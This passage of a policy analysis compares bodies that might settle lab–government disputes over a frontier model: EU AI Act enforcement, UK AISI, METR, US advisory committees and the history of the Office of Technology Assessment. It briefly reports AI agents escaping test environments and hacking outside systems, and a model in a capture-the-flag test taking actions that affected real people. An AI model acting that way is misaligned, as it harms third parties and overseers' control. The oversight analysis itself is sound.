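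In early October Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force is supposed to carry out a voluntary accord with six leading developers. Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November the administration had not said how it would check on them.

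### What the European Commission can do

Unlike the American arrangements, the EU's AI Act gives a public body the power to demand access to a model. It applies to general-purpose models on the European market and places extra duties on those that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

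Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to support this work. Members must be independent of AI developers, publish declarations of their interests and take instructions from nobody. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. It gives the Commission expertise from outside its own staff, but the Commission decides who joins and who stays on.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to. If the panel wants documents from a lab, it has to persuade the Commission to request them, because it can't demand them on its own.

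Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a lab's documents don't establish whether the lab is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risk. The Office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to do the evaluation.

If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the lab to reduce it. The Commission can also require the lab to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a lab that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the lab offers commitments that satisfy the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

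Under Article 94, a lab would know more about the case against it than Anthropic did in June. The article borrows safeguards from the EU's product safety rules, which require authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Authorities must also give the company at least ten working days to reply, except in urgent cases. Ten working days is two weeks, so a dispute over a dangerous model would probably test that exception early.

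The Commission may soon use these powers on the largest American labs. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The first dispute may be over jurisdiction, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents.

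If the cases go ahead, the Commission will investigate the labs, decide whether they broke the rules and set any fine. Its scientific panel can inform those decisions but cannot overrule them.

### Testing by consent in Britain

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press comparison. It is a research and testing body rather than a regulator, so it depends on labs to hand over their models.

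Labs have given the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) a lot of access to their models. For one evaluation, Anthropic let it test Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards switched off. The institute set the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left the model's internet access on, which was their normal practice at the time, though they have since changed it.

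UK AISI published its first account on 4 August, and a further investigation appeared alongside Anthropic's own analysis in October. This is good evidence that a government tester can get deep access by agreement and still publish results that embarrass the lab. The account is more believable because the results embarrassed the tester too. But the incident also shows that a test can become part of the dispute, because someone has to decide how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the testers' setup.

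Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, according to a critic's list discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026). UK AISI can publish its own interpretation of a test, but it can't delay a launch or require a lab to accept that interpretation. Anthropic was free to release Fable 5 even though the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

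### Private evaluators

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is an example of what a private evaluator can establish from a lab's own account. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, called their review relatively lightweight. They worked from an internal report that included examples Anthropic had kept out of the public one, but they had none of the wider access that Anthropic has since promised evaluators. In response to Anthropic's comments, they made small changes to their wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

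The reviewers judged the risk low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is less reassuring than the headline suggests, because the main reason for the low rating weakens as the models improve. The reviewers also found the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The unpublished examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public information did.

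A reviewer who works from a lab's report also depends on the lab to notice and disclose its own failures. The same August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but a reviewer reading an earlier report would have had little chance of finding it.

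Anthropic has tried to address the problem by giving outside evaluators internal access. In October it announced that six METR staff were getting company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

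Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information and used it heavily in METR's November study of AI-driven research. The company said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on them. Even with all the evidence in view, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it, so better access would not have produced a clear ruling.

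METR has also run a pilot across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the labs between 16 February and 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out on 19 May, about two months after that period ended. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR told supporters that periodic reviews of whole companies looked much more promising for misalignment than reviews tied to the launch of a single model. That seems right for misalignment, but a government that wants to withdraw a particular model at short notice needs an answer about that model.

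These evaluators are funded in different ways. METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations, including about $17 million raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED. It has said it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, although labs have given it free model access and computing credits. Other evaluators are businesses that labs hire. They can still be honest, but they have a reason to avoid findings that would lose them the next contract.

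Donor funding does not remove every conflict of interest. Gyges argues that under accountants' independence rules, METR staff would probably have to withdraw from the work because of their social ties to people at the labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' position, since bank supervisors have legal authority and the bank can't remove them.

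METR can still change what a lab does. When it criticised the research-automation section of Anthropic's February report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version (METR 2026). This influence was useful, but it depended on Anthropic wanting METR's approval. A government that had already made up its mind might not care about METR's opinion.

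### Could any of them bind both a lab and a government?

None of the six could. The Commission comes closest, because it can compel a lab to hand over a model and then remove that model from the European market. But if a lab disputes the Commission's technical judgment, the Commission is a party to the dispute. It also has no authority over the US government, so European users would have lost access to Fable 5 under the American order even if the Commission's testers had declared the model safe in June.

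Courts can bind both labs and governments. A lab can ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision, and American courts can strike down an unlawful order. But on complex technical assessments, EU judges usually overrule the Commission only for a manifest error, and American judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. A court might therefore decide a case on whether officials followed the right procedure, without ruling on whether the model was dangerous.

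The American government could agree to accept a tester's findings, but if it did so by executive order, the president or a successor could revoke the order. Trump rescinded the Biden administration's main AI order on his first day back in office. Binding the White House as well as the labs to a tester's findings would probably require an act of Congress.

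## Can advisory committees answer quickly and stay independent?

An advisory committee is a group of outside experts whose advice an agency may ignore. American officials already have legal authority to set one up for AI disputes without an act of Congress. Committees whose members were already in place have answered hard questions within days. Independence is a bigger problem than speed, because governments have suddenly dismissed whole committees.

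### What the law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that advise the executive branch. Before creating a committee, an agency must give public notice and determine that the committee is in the public interest, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. The agency then files a charter. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* lists the charter's contents, including the committee's objectives, duties, likely cost, number of meetings and end date. A charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it.

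Choosing an advisory committee's members can take far longer than writing its charter. Membership has to be balanced in points of view and in the work the committee has to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Selecting members of the committee that advises the US government on vaccines historically took about two years, according to federal judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Staff emailed dozens of professional bodies for names, candidates submitted letters of recommendation and ethics forms, and a steering committee reviewed the candidates in depth.

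Federal law normally bars members from advising on matters in which they have a financial stake. An agency can waive the bar if its need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict. The FDA has to post such waivers online at least 15 days before the meeting.

Agencies must also announce committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, hold them in public and have minutes ready within 90 days, according to the policy website PolicyRisk. If the Commerce Department had announced a meeting about Fable 5 on the night it issued its order, the notice period would have ended on 27 June, three days before the department lifted the controls. But the rules have long allowed shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, and a committee can close a session to discuss classified or commercially secret material.

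The main obstacle in June was that an advisory committee cannot meet unless a federal official calls or approves the meeting and approves the agenda. Katie Moussouris already sat on one of the Commerce Department's advisory committees, but she read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request.

### Ten days in public, or one day in private

On 13 April 2021, US health officials paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine because six of the nearly seven million people who had received it had developed a rare kind of blood clot. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) met in public the next day but declined to vote because members thought they had too little evidence. Officials gathered more cases, and on 23 April the committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccinations. The government lifted the pause the same day.

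The FDA's separate vaccine committee was almost as quick in 2020. It met on 10 December, 20 days after Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its Covid vaccine, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

These are the best precedents for a fast answer on a model. In the Johnson & Johnson case, an interim measure stayed in place while experts reviewed the evidence, and they were free to say that they did not yet know. But both committees already had vetted members who knew the subject, and agency staff who could give them data. An AI committee that began recruiting after a dispute broke out would lack both. It would also need someone to run the tests, because doctors routinely report blood clots, while a disputed jailbreak may exist only in a lab's files.

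Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) worked faster, mostly out of public view. It has no fixed membership. The government's chief scientific adviser picks experts to suit each emergency, which avoids the long American selection process but leaves the choice to a government official. SAGE first met about Covid on 22 January 2020. On 16 March it changed its advice and called for more social distancing as soon as possible. That evening Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the public to stop all non-essential contact.

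The government did not publish a list of participants in these meetings until May. It began releasing minutes at the end of that month, four months after the first meeting. In the meantime, the Guardian revealed that Johnson's chief political adviser, Dominic Cummings, had attended. Ministers said they were following the science, but outsiders had no way to check. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public.

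Secrecy probably made the advice worse as well as less trusted. Two parliamentary committees concluded in 2021 that groupthink had affected Britain's early response to Covid-19 and that outside experts had too little chance to challenge it. The scientists might have made the same mistakes in public, but other scientists could have pointed them out in February 2020. An AI panel would often have to withhold working exploits, but it should still publish its members' names and its conclusions.

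### How often the FDA follows its advisers

A quick answer is of little use if officials ignore it. The FDA has the best data on how often officials follow advice, because its committees usually vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings that the agency's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. The agency's eventual action matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases where the two could be compared, or 88 per cent. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* gives a similar rate, 85 per cent of 88 meetings.

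The FDA seems to follow negative votes less often than positive ones. By November 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had backed, but also 20 of the 60 that they had voted against. Most of this gap is probably not defiance, since one year after the vote the FDA was still withholding approval from 58 of the 66 drugs that had lost. When it did approve a drug after a negative vote, the median delay was 700 days, compared with 74 after a positive one, and new evidence may have arrived in the meantime. The FDA rarely called the committee back to look at any new evidence. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets this as a way to avoid outside scrutiny before a controversial reversal. That is plausible, though voting records can't establish a motive.

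The committees may have changed few decisions despite the 88 per cent match. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may predict what the FDA already plans to do, or that the FDA may arrange a committee to favour the answer it wants. It could do this through temporary members, who made up half of the 1,315 people who took part in the 88 meetings. The majority view of temporary members matched the FDA's action in 87.5 per cent of cases, compared with 80.7 per cent for permanent members. That difference could easily be chance, so it is not strong evidence that the FDA has been packing its committees.

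The FDA has been consulting its advisory committees less often, however, with meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. According to an earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues, over half of new drugs went to a committee before approval in 2010, compared with 6 per cent in 2021. An agency that decides when to consult a committee can keep a good record of following advice by not asking when it expects to disagree. This is a serious weakness in a dispute over an AI model, because the government is one of the parties and would also decide whether to consult anyone.

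Overruling a committee in public still hurts an agency. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Three of them resigned in protest, and the approval damaged the agency's reputation for years.

### Members' financial ties

Conflicts of interest are common on these committees, but they seem to change individual votes more than outcomes. In a 2006 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members recused themselves. In the 76 meetings about a specific product, excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed any vote's result.

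A much larger 2014 study by Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company that made the drug tended to vote in the drug's favour. The odds of a favourable vote were about five times as high for those who sat on that company's advisory board. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

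That last finding is encouraging for AI, where most people who know frontier models well have worked with several labs, but it may not carry over. Ties to rival drug companies create conflicting interests, whereas in a dispute between a lab and a government, labs share an interest in making it hard for officials to withdraw a model. A committee with members from five competing labs could still favour industry. It could favour the government if its members relied on government contracts.

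Disclosure before the meeting also misses payments made afterwards. Charles Piller, a reporter for the journal Science, traced payments to 107 doctors who had voted on drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the drugs' makers or competitors, and six received more than $1 million. These payments don't prove that any vote was bought, but a waiver system can't catch a reward that nobody has offered yet. A ban on taking lab money or jobs for a year or two after serving would address this more directly, though it would put off some good candidates.

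### The board that investigated hacks

The Cyber Safety Review Board is the closest precedent by subject. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, and it brought federal officials together with security specialists from private companies. It finished three reviews:

- Log4j, a flaw in a very widely used piece of software: February to July 2022, about five months.
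- Lapsus$, a gang of mostly young hackers: December 2022 to August 2023, about eight months.
- A Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service: August 2023 to April 2024, almost eight months.

This is far too slow for a dispute like the one over Fable 5, although the board was asking broader questions about what had gone wrong and what everyone should change. It had no power to compel evidence, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Its industry members do not seem to have made it reluctant to criticize companies. In its third review, the board blamed the break-in on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate.

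The government had more influence, at least over the choice of subject. Biden's order called for the first review to cover SolarWinds, a Russian operation that had reached several federal agencies, but the administration had the board review Log4j instead.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary issued a memo ending all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing misuse of resources. This removed everyone on the board. The members had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American phone companies, and never completed that review. The memo also covered the department's AI safety board, whose members included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

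The department had exempted the cyber board from the 1972 Act so that companies could share sensitive information in private. The exemption probably helped the board get evidence, but it also meant that nobody could use the Act's balance rule to challenge what happened to the board.

### The vaccine committee in court

The vaccine committee did have the Act's protection. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members, and he announced the first replacements two days later. Murphy accepted that the search for new members might have begun earlier, but calculated that even then it took less than four months, because Kennedy had only taken office in February.

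The new committee then changed the official advice on flu, Covid and hepatitis B vaccines. These votes mattered more than most advice because insurers generally have to cover the vaccines the committee recommends, once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts the recommendation. Congress had tied coverage to the committee's advice because it trusted the committee, and this link made the committee more valuable to anyone who could choose its members.

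The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Murphy ruled that they were likely to succeed in showing that Kennedy had broken the balance rule. By Murphy's count, only six of the 15 members at the time appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 of the appointments and the votes the new committee had taken.

The Act worked, but it took nine months and did not bring the old committee back. Only two members remained, too few for a quorum. In its *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government complained that the judge had gone too far, because suspending fewer members would have restored balance. It appealed only the part of the ruling about the 13 appointments. According to the list of filings in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, it filed its notice of appeal on 29 April but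 waited until 12 June to ask the court to hurry.

The appeal judges heard the case on 6 October. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that some judges had doubts about the order, and that the chief judge said it lacked any explanation of why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government blamed the order, arguing that a court might block any new appointees too.

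Former CDC director Rochelle Walensky told a medical conference that autumn that the gap had left questions about measles, flu and other vaccines unaddressed, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). She also described a new June 2026 charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. The health department was still taking nominations for new members in November. Medical societies have published their own recommendations in the meantime, but one of their leaders called this a "Band-Aid" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee.

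The rules have become weaker since Kennedy dismissed the old members. Agencies used to need a written plan for balancing each committee, and Murphy relied partly on the vaccine committee's plan to judge what balance would look like. The General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) removed that requirement in December 2025. A lab challenging a packed AI committee would now have less to cite, and would almost certainly get its ruling long after the dispute had ended.

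### A committee that the law says must be asked

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the safety of proposed nuclear reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has a firmer legal basis because Congress wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act. In 1956 the committee doubted there was enough evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, withheld the committee's report and issued a construction permit. A year later Congress added the committee to the Act, required it to review reactor applications, and required its reports to be public except where they contained classified information.

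These two duties address the weaknesses in the FDA's system. The regulator can still disagree with the committee, but it can't skip the review of a major application or hide an awkward answer. If a similar law had covered export orders on AI models, Commerce would have had to consult a committee about Amazon's report, and the public would know the committee's answer.

The committee has never been quick. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), a paper for a think tank that supports nuclear power, reports that reviews by the committee, managers and lawyers have at times taken up about a third of the schedule for a reactor's safety evaluation. The NRC has recently started running these reviews in parallel, which helped cut the planned review time for a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, from 27 months to 19.

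The government can also shrink a committee established by statute. Finan notes that the law establishes the NRC's committee but that much of what it reviews is a policy choice. In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. It also directed the committee to concentrate on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

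There is a reasonable case for some of this. Finan argues that when a company wants to build another copy of an approved reactor, the committee should review only what has changed. But deciding what counts as new is hard. AI labs release models every few weeks, and a lab or an agency that wanted to avoid a review could describe almost any of them as a small update.

The NRC's commissioners appoint the committee's members, so its independence also depends on theirs. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how Trump fired one commissioner in June 2025 and required White House review of the agency's draft rules. Three current officials told Camacho that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. The NRC's procedures for staff who disagree with it do not protect the outside committee.

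### The UN's scientific panel on AI

An international committee is harder for any one government to dismiss. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Its main product is an annual report that summarises research for governments without telling them what to do.

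The panel's trouble so far has been over money. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in September by the British outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which it had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

A shared donor is a weaker link than a job at a lab or shares in one, and the FDA evidence suggests that the kind of tie matters a lot. Some of the philanthropists who fund research on AI risk also put money into the labs early, so banning every such link would exclude many of the people best able to judge a model. But the UN would have been in a stronger position if it had disclosed the ties before a reporter did.

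Even with better disclosure, the panel would not be useful in a dispute like June's. The panel works from existing research on an annual cycle, and it cannot require a lab to hand over a model or a government to hand over its evidence.

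## What does the history of the Office of Technology Assessment show?

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and closed it in 1995. Because OTA worked for Congress, no president or cabinet secretary could dismiss its experts the way Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee. In 1984 OTA published a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plans for missile defence, and kept it in print when the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it. This is the closest precedent for an official adviser contradicting a government on a secret technical matter.

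### An adviser that belonged to Congress

In the 1960s Congress often had to judge a programme on the testimony of the scientists who wanted to run it. During the 1972 debate on OTA, the Republican congressman Charles Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" in expertise by executive agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The act Congress passed that year required the new office to give early warning of a technology's possible effects, good or bad.

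A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, with three members from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could remove the director sooner. The director led a permanent staff, most of them scientists, engineers and other professionals.

For each major study, OTA convened an outside panel of 12 to 20 people, including experts and representatives of industry, labour and consumers. It could do this without the charters and notices that executive agencies need for their advisory committees. The panel usually met three times, and as many as 100 other outsiders might comment on a draft. The study team chose which criticisms to accept, but it had to list the main criticisms and its replies in a memo to the director and the board. The finished report set out options with their advantages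 and drawbacks but made no recommendation.

The act required executive agencies to give OTA the information it asked for, and OTA's board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. But other parts of the act would have made OTA poorly suited to resolving an AI dispute. Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a full study, so a company had no way to bring a complaint. The act also barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. An office under the same rules could have demanded the Commerce Department's evidence against Fable 5, but it would have had to hire someone else to test the jailbreak.

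### Studies that took a year or two

OTA's first annual budget was $2 million, and its last full one, for 1995, was $21.3 million. In 2019 dollars, its budget peaked at about $35 million in 1992. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and OTA also hired many contractors. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

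According to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), the office produced 15 to 20 full reports a year. Each took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost $500,000 on average. *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (Reppert, 1988) reported that a full study usually took about 18 months. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later complained that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions.

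OTA's defenders replied that it also gave briefings and testimony, and wrote shorter papers when Congress was in a hurry. John Gibbons, the physicist who ran the office from 1979, told his board in a memo of 25 May 1984, *TAB Review of OTA Documents*, that committees liked the quicker papers. But he normally sent these to the board only two or three days before release, for information and not for approval. The paper that got OTA into trouble in 1984 was one of these quicker papers. OTA could therefore work faster than its critics admitted, but it did so by skipping some of the review that made its full reports credible.

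### The missile-defence paper

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. OTA expected Congress to ask about it, so it hired Ashton Carter to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could stop a Soviet attack. Carter was a physicist at MIT who had previously worked at OTA, and he became Defense Secretary in 2015.

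Warner gives the fullest account of what followed, but it is hostile and was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Carter and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's security programme, were cleared to hear about the design of particular nuclear weapons. In October 1983 Carter spent three days at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on a secret X-ray laser. The next month, with the work half done, two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, asked OTA to publish it before their committee's hearing in April.

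In March 1984 Carter and Sharfman showed a draft to an official in the Army's missile-defence office. On 10 April the official told them that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and to the office running Reagan's programme. According to Warner, Carter and Sharfman never asked the programme's office for clearance and apparently did not consult the Energy Department.

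OTA sent Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) to its board on 23 April, and one of the two senators released it the next day. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to be the basis for national policy or public expectations. Gibbons read much of the paper aloud at the hearing on 25 April. Politicians and commentators took it for OTA's official verdict, although the board had neither reviewed nor approved it. The board had not approved the spending either, because the paper cost $29,700 and the director could spend up to $30,000 without asking.

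On 4 June Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, which the Pentagon said contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a team from the missile-defence programme wrote detailed critiques. Three prominent physicists also wrote a detailed critique in a letter to a senator.

Gibbons asked three outsiders to read the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms of it: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. All three praised Carter's work and told Gibbons by telephone not to withdraw it. He reported this to the board on 13 July, 39 days after Taft's letter, and the paper stayed in print.

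### What 39 days settled

Thirty-nine days is fast for a disagreement between a small congressional office and the Pentagon. Gibbons could move quickly because the claim and the objections to it were written down and he needed only three people. Fable 5's controls lasted 18 days, so a review on the 1984 timetable would have finished too late, but three reviewers working full time could presumably have read one jailbreak report in a few days. They would have needed a written objection from the government, which did not write one in June.

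Warner dismissed all three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence only for Townes, who had publicly opposed the programme. Kent and Perry had spent much of their careers on American weapons, so they are hard to portray as opponents of the military. The stronger complaint is that Gibbons picked all three himself to review his own office's work. Anthropic created the same problem when it chose Katie Moussouris to read Amazon's report. Critics would have had much less to object to if the Pentagon had named one of the three reviewers and all of them had published written opinions.

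Even a perfect panel would not have settled the whole argument. Carter asked whether a shield could be nearly perfect, because Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons obsolete. A supporter could accept that it could not and still want the programme, believing that an imperfect shield might deter an attack.

Carter's answer has held up well. By 1988, Sharfman told Reppert that the main findings had become conventional wisdom and that even the missile-defence programme would agree with them. Sharfman was not neutral, and Senator Ted Stevens, the board's vice-chairman, still complained that OTA had become a focal point for dissidents. But that same year OTA finished a much longer study of the question, after almost two years' work. Adversary hearings at Dartmouth College also examined the question. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, OTA expected the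 system to "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real attack, mainly because of its software. No country has since built a near-perfect shield against a large nuclear attack.

Nobody ever settled the charge that Carter had given away secrets. A Livermore scientist told Stevens that the paper revealed ideas that the people Carter interviewed had protected or classified. Another senator asked the FBI to investigate, but the FBI said it needed a request from OTA's board or one of the agencies involved. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to make one, because it would have had to publicly identify the sensitive passages and admit that its own security procedures had been loose. A panel on AI would face the same problem if an official accused it of leaking, so before it sees anything secret, it would be wise to agree on who will clear its findings and by when.

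OTA and the Pentagon started drafting such a procedure after the dispute. The executive branch does not seem to have punished OTA by cutting off information. In a letter dated 10 August, less than a month after Gibbons reported to the board, OTA thanked the Central Intelligence Agency for an informative meeting on anti-satellite weapons (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984).

The dispute made OTA somewhat slower. In the May memo, which he wrote before Taft's letter, Gibbons proposed that the board review and authorise every paper on a particularly sensitive or controversial subject. The board normally took about two weeks to review a full report. This protected the office, but the papers most likely to matter in a dispute would come out later, and only after politicians had approved them.

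OTA still showed its independence in 1984. The Pentagon had no power over Gibbons's job or budget. Some of the paper's fiercest critics sat on OTA's board, but the board's votes were split evenly between the parties, so neither party could easily have forced a withdrawal alone. A body inside the Commerce Department, such as CAISI, has no comparable protection when its findings embarrass the department.

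### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995, promising to shrink the government, and began with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

The main argument against OTA was that other agencies could do the same work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that wrote Congress's budget, cited the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes. He conceded that OTA had done "a good job". Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Research Service was already busy. Representative Amo Houghton tried to save OTA's work by moving it into the Research Service with about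 a third less money, but Senate appropriators thought the merger would harm the Research Service, and the plan failed.

Inouye was right that nobody else did quite what OTA did. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later pointed out that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation. Many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do, and OTA gave them options instead. Those options were useful for writing laws, but a list of options wouldn't help settle a dispute about whether a jailbreak works.

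The charge of bias dated from OTA's first years, when political control was a real problem because board members had their own aides working inside the office. Representative Marjorie Holt resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, dominated it. To remedy the problem, the board stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing outside panels, and Gibbons kept the office out of partisan fights where he could, according to Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

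Some Republicans remained unconvinced, partly because of the missile-defence work. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms accused OTA of being obsessed with proving Reagan wrong. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied in 2016 that OTA's experts could see that the technology would not work as claimed, and said so. Even Warner thought the office's quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies, but he complained that a background paper could bypass them.

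The missile-defence papers probably lost OTA some Republican support it could have used in 1995, but there is little sign that they decided the vote to close it. In March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, Stevens had warned that work on such partisan issues could be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. But the office stayed open for another 11 years, and duplication was a more prominent charge in the 1995 debate. Goldman blames the closure on a lack of demand, because too few members ever used the office.

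The political scientist Bruce Bimber offered a broader explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), where he described OTA's neutrality as a strategy for survival. An expert who works for one president has reasons to be loyal to that president. OTA worked for many committees and for both parties, any of which might control its budget after the next election, so taking sides would have been dangerous. The strategy worked for two decades. But neutrality may not win strong supporters, and when the new majority wanted something to cut, few members had a strong reason to defend OTA.

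If Bimber is right, an AI adjudicator would be more neutral if both parties had a say in its appointments and budget than if it answered to one official. But it could not be as cautious as OTA, because each ruling on a disputed model would disappoint a lab or a government, and the losers would hold that against it when its budget was decided.

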